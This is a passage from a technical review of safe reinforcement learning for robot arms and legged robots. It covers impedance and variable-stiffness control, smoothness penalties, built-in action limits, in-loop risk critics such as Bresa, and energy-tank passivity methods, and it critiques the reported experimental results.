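Maps also go out of date. Xiong and colleagues handle this by treating the planned path as an elastic band. One force pulls each subgoal towards its neighbours, which straightens the path, and a learned force pushes it away from obstacles. A network sets the strength of the learned force from the last second of distance readings. In one test, the map showed part of an obstacle that no longer existed. The adjustment brought the path about 12% closer to the real obstacle on average, and no subgoal's region touched it. The test used a single small maze, so it is weak evidence about cluttered rooms.

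Even with a perfect map, the margin rules out routes the robot could have taken. If the region around each subgoal has a radius of 20 cm, the planner rejects every gap narrower than 40 cm. A robot that usually strays only 10 cm might pass through a 35 cm gap without touching anything, but it has to go around. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied $\epsilon'$. A smaller margin could raise both the reward and the cost. A more accurate controller raises the reward and lowers the cost, because halving the tracking error also halves the narrowest gap the planner can use.

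Tasks that involve touch may leave no room for a safety margin. The peg in the maze has only 10 mm of free space on each side. A planner that required 20 cm of clearance could not send the peg into the channel, and one that allowed contact would need to predict how hard the peg would press.

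## Making the motion itself less harmful: compliance, smoothness and force limits (2019 to 2024)

The robot in the maze task has no camera and finds its way by touch, so its peg would hit the walls even with perfect subgoals. A designer can still limit how hard the peg presses and how abruptly the arm moves. Most methods for this change what an action can do to the robot and its surroundings, without rejecting any of the policy's actions.

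### The arm as a spring and a damper

Under impedance control, a robot arm behaves as if a spring and a damper connected its tip to the target. At every control step, the controller measures the tip's position $x$ and velocity $v$ and pushes with the force

$$F=K\,(x_{\text{target}}-x)+D\,(v_{\text{target}}-v).$$

The stiffness $K$ sets how hard the arm pulls for each metre of distance from the target. The damping $D$ acts on the difference in speed and keeps the arm from bouncing.

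Once a wall has stopped the peg and the arm is still, the damping term is zero, so the force depends only on the stiffness and the distance to the target. A target 3 cm behind the wall gives 30 newtons at 1,000 N/m but only 9 at 300 N/m, so the same bad target does less damage with a softer arm.

Lower stiffness reduces accuracy. A friction force of 5 newtons on the peg holds the tip 5 mm short of its target at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, and 17 mm short at 300 N/m.

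The formula also covers only the controller's push, not the initial impact. If a mass $m$ arrives at speed $v$ and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness $k$, the force peaks at about $v\sqrt{mk}$. For example, if a 3 kg mass arrives at 0.1 m/s and the contact stiffness is 10,000 N/m, the force peaks at about 17 newtons. The controller's own stiffness hardly affects this peak, because its spring is much softer than the contact. To reduce the peak, the arm has to move more slowly or carry less mass.

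### Letting the policy choose the stiffness

With a fixed stiffness, the policy can control the contact force only by choosing how far behind the wall to put the target. Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, let it choose the stiffness as well. *RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2021) writes the resulting action as

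$$a=(\Delta x,\ k_{\text{pos}},\ k_{\text{ori}}),$$

where $\Delta x$ is the desired change in the tip's position and orientation, and the other two terms each hold three stiffness values, one set for position and one for orientation.

This makes safety part of the action. The policy sets in advance how hard the arm will press against anything in its way, and the spring then responds at every control step without a new decision. Martín-Martín and colleagues run the policy at 20 Hz and the controller at 500 Hz, so the arm can respond 25 times per decision.

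They compared this kind of action with fixed stiffness and with commands such as joint velocities. In a simulated door-opening task, an arm with low fixed stiffness could not overcome the door's friction. With high fixed stiffness, it opened the door but exerted more force. The policy learned faster with a medium fixed stiffness that suited the door than with variable stiffness, though the final rewards were similar, so a designer who already knows the right stiffness gains little by having the policy learn it.

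Variable stiffness had a clearer advantage when the robot had to wipe a table with varying friction, without knowing where the surface was. The variable-stiffness policy pressed with a mean force of 28 newtons, below the arm's 40-newton payload. Policies with other kinds of action either pressed harder on average or pressed too lightly to wipe. But only a small penalty in the reward discouraged forces above 40 newtons, so the policy wasn't guaranteed to stay below that limit. On a real arm without force sensing, it wiped more than three quarters of the mark in 8 of 10 trials. In one of the two failures, the arm moved abruptly and triggered a separate safety stop.

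*RMPs for Safe Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Manipulation* calls the restriction to the tip of the arm both the greatest strength and the greatest weakness of this approach. A policy can learn to touch a table gently with the tool while ignoring what the elbow might hit.

### SRL-VIC: learned stiffness in a blind maze

*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) adds variable stiffness to Recovery RL, in which a recovery policy takes over when a safety critic estimates a high risk. The robot moves through a maze that models the job of laying electric cables inside walls. It has to push obstacles aside to reach the exit, so it can't simply avoid force.

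Each action specifies a displacement of up to 3 cm along each of two axes, as well as two stiffness values between 300 and 1,000 N/m. One stiffness value applies along the direction of motion and the other across it, so the arm can push firmly forwards and still give way to a wall at its side.

The critic and the recovery policy receive only six force and torque readings, while the task policy also receives the peg's position because it has to learn the route. Without the position, the critic and the recovery policy can't memorise where the walls are and have to estimate risk from contact. The critic should therefore transfer more easily to a new maze, but it can't detect a wall that the peg hasn't touched yet.

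Zhang and colleagues trained the critic in advance on data from a simulated robot that started near one of six points in the maze and moved in random directions. They recorded 40,018 steps, 185 of which involved a violation. In a later test with 200 random actions, the critic's risk estimates were higher for longer moves and stiffer settings, consistent with the spring formula.

However, its settings leave very little warning. The discount factor is 0.65 and the threshold is 0.7. Under the paper's equation, a violation that is certain at the next step has a value of only 0.65, so an exact critic would never trigger the recovery policy in time. If the program instead counts a violation in the same step as the action that causes it, that action has a value of 1 and the recovery policy can replace it. Even then, an exact critic would not flag a violation two steps away.

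The researchers compared SRL-VIC with three simpler systems, training each one three times for 1,500 episodes:

- Variable stiffness without a recovery policy came second overall. It completed the task fairly often but committed more violations than SRL-VIC.
- A recovery policy with stiffness fixed at 300 N/m had the fewest violations of all, but the robot got stuck at the obstacles. Along one axis, a 3 cm step at this stiffness can push with at most 9 newtons once the arm has settled.
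- A recovery policy with stiffness fixed at 1,000 N/m had more violations than SRL-VIC and fewer successes.

A low violation count like the soft robot's can be misleading, because a robot that gets stuck breaks no rules. The soft robot's training took 68 hours on average, compared with 14 for SRL-VIC, because episodes in which it got stuck ran for all 500 steps. An episode ends early only if the robot succeeds, breaks a rule or leaves through the entrance. SRL-VIC had the most successes and the second-fewest violations, but it took slightly longer than the stiff robot to finish the maze.

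The final SRL-VIC policy completed 100 of 100 simulated tests without a violation, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. On a real arm, with piles of bolts as obstacles, the policy at first succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and got stuck at a turn in the other. Zhang and colleagues blamed differences between the simulated and real physics, and imprecise force sensing in the simulator. They retrained the policy in simulation, adding noise to its observations that drifted over time instead of changing independently at each step. The retrained policy succeeded in 6 of 6 trials. The noise plausibly helped, but with so few trials the improvement could also be luck.

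The policy also coped with a longer maze, with extra wall segments and with pegs between 1 and 4 cm wide. In a maze of a third shape, it failed to find the exit but did not exceed the force limit. This fits the division of inputs, since the task policy had learned the route through one particular maze, while the critic's knowledge of contact didn't depend on the route. But this was only one maze, and a robot that gets stuck has fewer chances to press too hard. In 2025, members of the same group added a reflex that can stop a movement between decisions.

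### From a limit on stiffness to a limit on force

Changing the stiffness during a movement creates a hazard of its own. A spring stretched by 3 cm stores 0.135 joules at 300 N/m and 0.45 joules at 1,000 N/m. If the policy raises the stiffness while the peg is stuck, the controller adds the difference, and the arm can release that energy as a sudden movement when the peg comes free. *CR-VLA-Force* (2026) describes one remedy, an energy tank, which is a running budget that limits how much energy such changes can add.

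*Safe and Optimal Variable Impedance Control via Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets the policy explore only stiffness schedules that pass a mathematical stability test and stay within the motors' limits. The test assumes the arm moves freely, so the guarantee does not yet cover contact, where variable stiffness is most useful.

He and Deng (2026), in *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, separate the part of the problem that a controller can guarantee from the part that a policy has to learn. Their simulated robot pushes a peg into a hole tilted by 17 degrees, with friction it can't observe. Each task comes with a force limit and a permitted range of stiffness settings. The policy requests a setting, and the controller clips the request to the permitted range:

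$$K=\min\big(K_{\max},\ \max(K_{\min},\,K_{\text{requested}})\big).$$

The controller also limits how fast the setting can change. These limits guarantee that the stiffness stays in range whatever the policy outputs, but they do not guarantee a safe force, because force also depends on friction, alignment and speed. The policy therefore receives the force limit as an input, and during training its reward falls as the force approaches that limit.

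The robot completed 85.8% of insertions without exceeding the force limit, compared with 50.1% for a controller fixed at a mid-range setting. The policy also changed how fast it advanced depending on the force limit, while a version that was not given the limit did not. This adjustment probably matters, because stiffness alone had a modest effect. In earlier tests with fixed settings, the 95th percentile of the peak force rose by only 1.3 newtons from the softest setting to the stiffest, while the force limits ranged from 6.5 to 9 newtons. The results come from simulation, and the robot always knew exactly where the hole was.

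A missed force limit matters more when the robot touches a person. Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ContactRL*, trained a robot arm to pick small objects out of a person's palm. They argue that variable stiffness gives no formal limit on force or energy and depends too much on how stiffly each person holds their hand. Their policy chooses only displacements, and its reward includes a term for contact force. The paper gives separate formulas for forces below and above the 50-newton limit, but both simplify to

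$$r_{\text{force}}=50-F_N,$$

where $F_N$ is the force on the hand in newtons. A touch of 10 newtons earns 40 points and one of 60 newtons loses 10. Without this term, 52% of simulated attempts exceeded the limit. With it the figure was 13%, and after the researchers increased its weight and added terms for smoothness and for slowing down near the hand, it fell to 0.2%.

For the real robot, they added a filter that limits the kinetic energy of the gripper to 0.30 joules. The stated mass is 0.93 kg, so the filter scales down any command faster than

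$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.30}{0.93}}\approx 0.8\ \text{m/s}.$$

In 360 handovers with 12 participants, the force stayed below 10 newtons. This is good evidence for the tested task, but the participants were told to act cautiously, and some moved their hands slightly to help the robot.

Mulkana and colleagues also say the energy limit guarantees that the force stays below 50 newtons, but this holds only if the contact is soft enough. By the same spring calculation as before, the force of an impact with energy $E$ peaks at $\sqrt{2Ek}$. With 0.30 joules, it reaches 50 newtons at a contact stiffness of about 4,200 N/m, and a hand braced against a table may well be stiffer than that. The calculation also leaves out the force the controller keeps applying after the impact.

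The 50-newton limit comes from earlier studies of contact between people and robots, not from a safety standard. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, sets separate force and pressure limits for different parts of the body and permits more force in a brief impact than in sustained clamping. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218 incorporates this material. A reward with one force limit for all contact, like the one in *ContactRL*, does not distinguish between parts of the body or between brief impact and sustained clamping.

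### Commands that wear out the motors

A policy can also damage a robot that isn't touching anything. In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) studied policies whose commands oscillate rapidly. These oscillations could overheat their drone's motors or prevent it from flying.

The problem appeared even in a very simple task, where an agent had to follow a moving goal on a line. The best action was to move by the remaining distance, but the trained policies behaved almost like a switch, pushing hard one way and then the other, and nothing in the reward discouraged this.

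Their method, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the usual training objective $J$:

$$J_{\text{CAPS}}=J-\lambda_T\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(s_{t+1})\|-\lambda_S\,\|\pi(s_t)-\pi(\bar s_t)\| .$$

The first penalty grows with the difference between the actions for two consecutive states. The second grows with the difference between the actions for the current state and a slightly altered copy $\bar s_t$, so that sensor noise has less effect on the commands. The weights $\lambda_T$ and $\lambda_S$ set the strength of each penalty.

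The table shows results from real test flights. The tracking error is the average difference between the rotation speed the pilot requested and the drone's actual rotation speed.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amperes) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional controller | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Earlier learned controller | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| First penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 |
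| Second penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS used 79% less current than the earlier learned controller and 40% less than the conventional controller, but its tracking error was almost twice that of the earlier learned controller. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. They had also replaced the earlier controller's elaborate reward with a simpler one, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference between the two learned controllers.

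Smoothing the commands after they leave the policy can make control worse. When the researchers put standard filters on the output of a trained network, the network overcompensated because the system no longer responded as it had in training. Two filters caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to a complete loss of control. The researchers also found that policies were more prone to jitter when they ran much faster than the machine could respond, which is another drawback of running the policy at the rate of the control loop.

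Smoothness can conflict with safety in an emergency. If a person steps in front of a robot, the right action changes abruptly, and the first penalty discourages abrupt changes. Because it is only a penalty, the policy can still learn to brake hard if a collision reduces the reward enough, but the designer has to weigh smoothness against collision avoidance.

Researchers have since adapted CAPS to other machines and refined its penalties. *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car* (2023) extends it to a small car that steers by camera. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites the CAPS experiments as evidence that the penalty on consecutive actions matters more for smoothness than the other penalty. In the drone flights, however, the other penalty alone gave smoother commands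 than the penalty on consecutive actions, although tracking was worse. *ContactRL* includes a smoothness term in the reward, and its average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was 931 m/s³, compared with 1,355 and 3,924 for two standard safe learning methods. The reward had several other terms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the smoothness term.

### Limits built into the action

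A penalty makes harmful commands less likely. A designer can rule some of them out by changing what the policy's output means. Kiemel and Kröger (2020), in *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints*, have the policy output a number $m$ between −1 and 1 for each joint. The controller first calculates the lowest and highest acceleration the joint can safely have at the next decision, and then maps $m$ onto that range:

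$$a=a_{\min}+\frac{1+m}{2}\,(a_{\max}-a_{\min}).$$

If the safe range is −4 to 2 rad/s², an output of 0 gives −1 and an output of 1 gives 2. When the joint is moving fast near the end of its travel, the range might shrink to between −4 and −3. Every possible output then makes the joint brake, so even a random policy can't choose an unsafe acceleration.

The range of safe accelerations is hard to calculate because an acceleration can be harmless for the next tenth of a second and still leave the joint too little room to stop. The method therefore calculates the hardest braking that the limits on acceleration and jerk allow, and accepts only accelerations after which this braking would still stop the joint in time. It also accounts for the time between the policy's decisions, so the guarantee holds at 10 decisions a second as well as at 240.

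To test this, Kiemel and Kröger trained a simulated arm to move all its joints as fast as possible, and compared the built-in range with two kinds of penalty. At 20 decisions a second, none of 1,000 movements broke a limit with the built-in range. With a gradual penalty for approaching the limits, 1.2% of movements broke one, and with a penalty only for crossing them, 41.5% did. The arm was also fastest with the built-in range, because it could work right up to its limits without losing reward for being close to them.

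The calculation treats each joint separately, so it can't prevent collisions or excessive motor torque, which depend on all the joints together. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) handles these by checking each action before the robot carries it out. A physics simulator runs the proposed motion for 0.1 seconds, followed by a full stop. If the simulated motion breaks no limit, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows the braking motion that passed the check one step earlier, so it always has a tested way to stop.

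In simulation, the torque check reduced the share of episodes with a torque violation from 52.3% to zero for one arm and from 84.3% to zero for two arms sharing a workspace. The single arm reached 8% fewer targets, and the pair reached 27% fewer. The collision check kept a planned distance of 1 cm between objects, but the actual distance fell as low as 0.2 cm in some tests. The margin was needed because the checks ran at only 100 Hz and the arms did not follow their planned paths exactly.

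The simulator needs the position and shape of every obstacle, and Kiemel and Kröger exclude obstacles that move on their own. Their torque limit applies to the simulated motion. If the arm hits a person who is missing from the simulation, the movement will already have passed the check, and the force of the impact will depend on the arm's speed and on how hard its controller pushes to stay on the path.

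## Moving the risk check into the control loop (2025)

A soft arm presses on a wall with less force, but it keeps pressing until the policy makes its next decision. In SRL-VIC, the maze robot with learned stiffness, the safety critic estimates the risk of each target and stiffness once, before the arm starts to move. *Bresa*, a later system by Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, repeats the estimate at every control step and can stop a movement that has become dangerous.

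They argue that existing safety methods act mainly when the policy makes a decision and overlook risks that appear while the controller carries it out. This is accurate for Recovery RL and SRL-VIC, but less so for safe robot learning as a whole. The shield by Xiong and colleagues already monitored the robot between subgoals. *A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) describes a system that detects unexpected collisions immediately and keeps the contact force small.

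Zhang and colleagues respond that this earlier system counteracts outside forces but treats its own impedance controller's intended forces as safe. In the maze, where the peg has to push spheres aside, the intended push may itself be dangerous. They also mention a system that combines a learned planner with a model-based controller, which needs the obstacles' positions and a model of the robot's motion. Bresa needs neither because it learns from experience which contacts are risky.

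### How the reflex works

The design imitates reflexes in vertebrates, which the spinal cord triggers without waiting for the brain. A movement in Bresa goes through these steps:

1. The task policy chooses a high-level action $a$, such as a target 3 cm ahead.
2. The controller calculates the next small step $\hat a$ along the straight line to the target.
3. The safety critic estimates the risk $Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat s,\hat a)$ of taking that step from the robot's current state $\hat s$.
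4. If the estimate is no higher than a threshold, the controller carries out the step and measures the new state. It then returns to step 2, unless the robot has reached the target, run out of time or ended the episode.
5. If the estimate is above the threshold, the controller abandons the rest of the movement, and the recovery policy chooses the next high-level action.

The critic, a network like the one in Recovery RL, can permit a firm push in one situation and reject it in another, depending on the peg's position, speed and stiffness. A simple force limit would stop the peg at the same force reading every time.

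Bresa moves the risk check into the control loop instead of adding a second check. Its algorithm estimates the risk of only the next small step, not of the full 3 cm move. If the task policy picks a bad target, the robot starts moving towards it and stops when the next step looks too risky. This suits dangers that arise during the move, but it does not screen out bad targets in advance.

The published algorithm also checks the recovery policy's small steps, whereas Recovery RL runs a recovery action without checking it. The added check can prevent a harmful recovery action. But if the critic rejects the first step of every recovery action, the robot never starts one, and a peg that is already pressing on a wall may stay there.

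### How far the robot drifts during one action

Zhang and colleagues first tested Bresa on a navigation task, in which a point crosses an area of 100 by 80 units with six rectangular obstacles and several narrow gaps. A high-level action moves the point by up to 3 units. The controller divides it into steps of 0.2 units, and the simulator adds random noise to each one:

$$\hat s_{k+1}=\hat s_k+\hat a_k+\text{noise},$$

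where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 along each axis. A full-length action takes 3/0.2 = 15 steps. Independent errors partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of steps. After 15 steps it is √15 × 0.02, or about 0.08 units per axis.

Suppose a move is meant to end 0.1 units from the side of an obstacle. Drift of this size carries the point into the obstacle about 10% of the time. A critic that correctly estimated this risk at the start would approve the move with a threshold of 0.30. A check at each step uses the point's actual position, so it can react when the point has drifted 0.07 units towards the obstacle.

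The drift is still small compared with the length of the move. A margin of 0.2 units, the length of one small step, would cover about 99% of the drift, so noise alone is unlikely to explain a large difference between checking once and checking at every step in this task.

### How much warning the critic gives

As in Recovery RL, the discount factor limits how early the critic can raise an alarm. In the navigation task, Bresa uses $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.65$. A violation that is certain to happen then has a value of 0.42 when it is two transitions away and 0.27 when it is three away, so with a threshold of 0.30 an exact critic first raises the alarm two transitions before the violation. The comparison method, which checks only once per decision, uses $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.80$. The value is then 0.33 at five transitions and 0.26 at six, so the alarm comes five transitions before the violation.

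A transition here is one record in the training data, which normally covers a whole high-level action or the part of it that the robot completed. The critic trains on these records, but the controller uses it to evaluate single small steps. For each step, the critic estimates how soon a violation would follow if the robot moved 0.2 units and then continued with ordinary decisions. Two transitions can therefore cover one small step and one full action, up to 3.2 units in total. If the critic had trained on control steps instead, the same discount factor would give a warning only 0.4 units ahead.

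This distance may be much less than 3.2 units near obstacles, where reflexes cut many actions short. The warning also comes late if the critic underestimates the risk. In the maze, where the threshold is 0.45 and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ is 0.675, a violation that is certain to occur two transitions away has a value of 0.456. Underestimating this value by 0.006 would delay the warning by a whole transition.

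Even a fast risk check leaves little time to react when the arm hits a stiff surface. In a hypothetical example, a 3 kg mass moving at 0.2 m/s hits a surface with a stiffness of 10,000 N/m. The contact force passes 30 newtons after about 18 milliseconds, which leaves time for one or two checks at 100 Hz. If the recovery policy then moves the target 3 cm behind the peg at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the controller pulls back with 30 newtons, which alone would take 20 milliseconds to stop the mass. To keep the force below the 30-newton limit, the critic has to flag the risk before the impact or just as it begins.

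### Recording the movement the robot made

When a reflex interrupts a movement, the robot has carried out only part of the action that the policy chose. Bresa puts the executed part in the training data. If $p_k$ is the robot's position before high-level action $k$, the recorded action is

$$a'_k=p_{k+1}-p_k .$$

Suppose the task policy sends the peg 3 cm to the right, but the reflex stops it after 1.2 cm, when it has also drifted 0.1 cm sideways. The record then contains the actual move of 1.2 cm to the right and 0.1 cm sideways.

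Recovery RL instead records the action the task policy proposed. This suits a system that replaces a rejected action before the robot moves, possibly with one in the opposite direction.

In Bresa, an interrupted movement is a shorter version of the proposed one, and the task policy could have chosen it directly. A record of the executed movement also stays accurate when the critic changes. After further training, a 1.2 cm move from the same position will still end in about the same place, but a 3 cm proposal would end there only if the critic interrupted it at the same point. Training on the executed movement is even more important for the critic, which might otherwise learn that a 3 cm move towards a wall is safe when the peg avoided the wall only because a reflex stopped it.

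One drawback of this choice is that the task policy gets no direct record that its 3 cm proposal leads to an alarm, so it may keep making that proposal. Recovery RL solved this problem by relabelling.

The formula also fits free motion better than contact. If a wall stops the peg immediately, the recorded displacement is zero however hard the spring pushes. The critic may be able to infer what happened from the force readings in the robot's state, but not from the recorded displacement. Zhang and colleagues say that executed actions worked better in preliminary studies, but they give no figures.

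### Teaching the critic about small moves

A critic in the control loop evaluates only small moves, but the recordings used for SRL-VIC contained moves of all sizes equally often. When Zhang and colleagues trained Bresa's critic on such recordings, its initial estimates were poor and the robot learned much less well. They therefore added more small moves to the data, which they call minorization.

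For the navigation task, they recorded 100,000 random moves, shrinking each to the length of one control step with a probability of 25%. They then discarded safe records until violations made up 5% of the data, because the critic otherwise had too few violations to learn from. For the maze, they drew move lengths from an exponential distribution and rejected any above 3 cm. This shifted the data only fairly mildly towards small moves, with about 62% shorter than 1.5 cm, compared with 50% under uniform sampling.

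Before the robot attempted the task, Bresa's critic learned from maze recordings of 50,000 moves, 6,034 of which caused a violation. SRL-VIC's critic had started with only 185 violations in a set of similar size. Zhang and colleagues list the need for so many recordings as a limitation. On a real arm, 6,000 forceful collisions could cause a lot of wear or damage, so this stage depends heavily on simulation.

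### Results in navigation and in the maze

The baseline was the group's earlier type of system, with a task policy, a recovery policy and a critic that checks each decision once. In the maze, both systems also chose the arm's stiffness. Zhang and colleagues trained each system on both tasks from 12 random seeds. The table shows average totals over all of training. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the number of episodes that ended in neither success nor violation, mostly because the robot ran out of steps.

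| Task | System | Successes | Violations | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 120 episodes | Bresa | 61.75 | 1.08 | 57.2 |
| Navigation, 120 episodes | Baseline | 12.50 | 2.08 | 105.4 |
| Maze, 500 episodes | Bresa | 81.6 | 165.6 | 252.8 |
| Maze, 500 episodes | Baseline | 10.5 | 271.1 | 218.4 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the ratio of successes to violations, which was about 57 for Bresa and 6 for the baseline in navigation, and 0.49 and 0.04 in the maze. Most of this improvement came from more successes. In navigation, Bresa succeeded almost five times as often as the baseline and had half as many violations, a reduction of one per 120 episodes. In the maze, it succeeded nearly eight times as often and had 39% fewer violations. These results are strong evidence that the complete system learns faster, and weaker evidence that it is safer.

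In navigation, the baseline rarely hit an obstacle but failed to reach the goal in about 105 of 120 episodes. This may be because a check on whole actions rejects every long move near a narrow gap, so the recovery policy keeps taking over and the point makes little progress. Bresa can start the same move and continue for as long as each step looks safe. Its critic's estimate is also easier to make, because the result of a 0.2-unit step is more predictable than that of a 3-unit move.

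About a third of Bresa's maze episodes still ended with a force above 30 newtons, which would be unacceptable if the robot were learning in contact with fragile equipment or a person. Performance also varied widely between seeds, and three of the twelve training runs produced almost three quarters of the successes. Those three averaged 236.3 successes and 148.0 violations, so the other nine averaged only about 30 successes and 171 violations.

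Zhang and colleagues then tested the best trained model, which completed 196 of 200 simulated runs, with two violations. After they extended its training from 500 to 1,500 episodes, it completed all 10 runs on a real arm without a violation. Some runs had added obstacles, and in one a person pushed the arm with a stick. The recovery policy, which was meant for this sort of disturbance, intervened in the run with the stick. Ten successes are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence.

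The real-arm test did not include the baseline. SRL-VIC had completed 100 of 100 simulated tests after 1,500 episodes of training, so checking once per decision can also produce a reliable policy in this maze. The two studies used different settings, so their scores are hard to compare directly, but the tests of finished policies do not show an advantage for Bresa.

### Whether faster checks explain the improvement

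If the reflex helps by catching drift, its advantage should grow with the noise. Zhang and colleagues tested three noise levels in the navigation task, with 20 seeds each. Bresa's ratio of successes to violations was 292% higher than the baseline's at a noise standard deviation of 0.02, 750% higher at 0.04 and 656% higher at 0.08. At 0.08, a full move drifts by about 0.31 units per axis, four times as much as in the main experiment.

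The larger advantage at the two higher levels fits their explanation, although it did not keep rising. A test without noise would have been more informative. If Bresa still had a large advantage with no drift, most of that advantage would have to come from something else.

The noise study's results are also inconsistent with the main results. A 292% increase makes the ratio about 3.9 times the baseline's, but the main experiment's averages at the same noise level differ by a factor of 9.5. Different settings or a different way of averaging may explain this. In another study, which varied the discount factors, Zhang and colleagues report that both systems succeeded about equally often and differed mainly in violations, whereas successes differed fivefold in the main experiment. They acknowledge that performance depends strongly on such settings.

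The bigger problem is that Bresa changes three things at once. It checks more often, trains on executed actions and starts with more small moves in its data. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that isolates the effect of checking more often. They could have kept the training method and data fixed and run the same system with a check at every step, every fifth step and once per action. They also don't compare the learned critic with a fixed force limit checked at the same rate, which would show whether a learned critic is necessary in the maze.

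An appendix to *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Genoa, lists 10 decisions and 100 control steps per second for Bresa. It describes Bresa as moderately sensitive to control rates between 50 and 200 Hz but gives no results. These figures may describe a different version of the system, because the appendix also lists a risk threshold of 0.7 and a force limit of 20 newtons, while the original paper has 0.45 and 30.

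Each task also has one fixed layout, and only the maze involves contact. Bresa's state includes the peg's position, which SRL-VIC left out of its critic's input. If Bresa's critic uses the position, as the equations suggest, it may partly memorise where the walls are. A test in new mazes would show whether Bresa still reacts faster there.

### Fast intervention on a running robot

Legged robots face a similar problem at much higher speed. *Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a four-legged robot to run at up to 3.1 m/s among obstacles. One policy drives the robot towards the goal, and a recovery policy takes over when a network predicts a collision. Both policies output targets for the robot's 12 joints, and a simple controller turns these targets into motor torques.

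This design has no slow decision loop in which the policy picks a subgoal. He and colleagues reject a separate high-level planner for fast running because it does not account for how far the legs stray from its commands. Zhang and colleagues use large actions so that the policy can learn from less experience. He and colleagues had less need for this because they trained with 1,280 simulated environments in parallel, and their running policy converged within about 20 minutes.

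Their network estimates a reach-avoid value, which shows whether the running policy will reach the goal without a collision on the way. The value satisfies

$$V(s)=\max\big\{\zeta(s),\ \min\{\,l(s),\ V(s')\}\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state, $\zeta(s)$ is positive in a collision, and $l(s)$ is zero or negative at the goal. A collision makes the value positive whatever happens later. If the robot has reached the goal safely, the value is zero or negative. In every other state the next state matters, so information about a collision or a safe arrival spreads backwards along the path.

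Training uses a version of this equation with a discount factor of 0.999999, so a collision hundreds of steps away still affects the estimate. He and colleagues can look this far ahead because they train the network on 200,000 runs of a finished policy. Bresa's critic predicts the results of policies that are still learning, so its predictions would quickly become outdated over such a long horizon.

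The recovery policy takes over when the estimated value reaches −0.05, slightly before the predicted boundary at zero. The system then searches for a forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate from which the running policy could continue safely. Among the safe options, it picks the one that brings the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds. The recovery policy makes the legs follow that command as fast as possible, and may brake by letting the knees touch the ground.

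He and colleagues tested three trained versions of each system in simulation, with 10,000 episodes per version and eight obstacles in an area of 5.5 by 4 metres:

| System | Successes | Collisions | Ran out of time | Average speed when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running policy alone | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| With recovery | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |

The safeguard prevented about three quarters of the collisions, but in most of those episodes the robot ran out of time instead. The safeguard could stop the robot from crashing into a dense group of obstacles but not find a way round them. This is still clearly safer, because a robot that stops short of its goal usually does less harm than one that hits something at 2 m/s.

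One comparison shows how much the quality of the risk estimate matters, apart from the rest of the safeguard. Because collisions are sudden, He and colleagues relabelled the ten steps before each one with gradually rising values. Without this relabelling, the collision rate was 14.7% instead of 5.7%, even with the same recovery policy. Early and accurate warning therefore accounted for more than half of the total reduction from 21.7% to 5.7%. They did not test different checking rates, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from checking more often.

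On a real robot, the full system succeeded in at least 9 of 10 runs at each of three sites. It also dodged moving people and a stroller in demonstrations, although it had learned its risk estimates with stationary obstacles. He and colleagues warn that an object moving faster than the recovery policy can move the robot may still hit it. The only collision in one dim corridor happened because the network that measures distances from camera images missed an object, and checking the same distances more often would not have revealed it. That network takes 9 milliseconds per image when it has the onboard computer to itself, and longer when it shares the computer with other programs. In 9 milliseconds, a robot at top speed travels nearly 3 cm.

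### Stability after an interruption

A reflex can also change the arm's stiffness abruptly, which may add energy to a stretched spring. When the spring is stretched 3 cm, switching from the softest setting to the stiffest adds enough energy to accelerate a 3 kg mass from rest to about 0.46 m/s. A fast system can make such changes more often, and repeated changes may cause vibrations even if each one looks safe on its own. Zhang acknowledges in the thesis that fast intervention does not fully settle whether the arm remains stable during sustained contact.

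Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025), in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, address this with passivity, the condition that a system cannot release more energy than it has stored or received. Their controller budgets the spring's energy with an energy tank, whose content $E_T$ must satisfy

$$E_{\min}\le E_T\le E_{\max}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \dot E_T\ge \dot E_{\min}.$$

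The first condition limits how much energy the tank can hold or supply. The second limits how fast the energy can leave, since $\dot E_{\min}$ is negative. Without the second condition, a tank with 2 joules to spare could release all of them in 10 milliseconds. With a limit of 10 joules per second, it could release at most 0.1 joules in that time.

A filter between the policy and the controller can enforce both conditions, but changing the policy's commands may disrupt the task. Training the policy to meet the conditions makes it use energy more carefully, but doesn't guarantee that it will meet them. The researchers therefore combine the two, so the policy learns to meet the conditions and the filter corrects its commands when it doesn't.

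Even a passive arm can press too hard, because a stretched spring that holds the peg still against a wall uses no energy from the tank. The energy limits can prevent a sudden release or a growing vibration, but the robot still needs a force limit or a critic to detect that it is pushing too hard.

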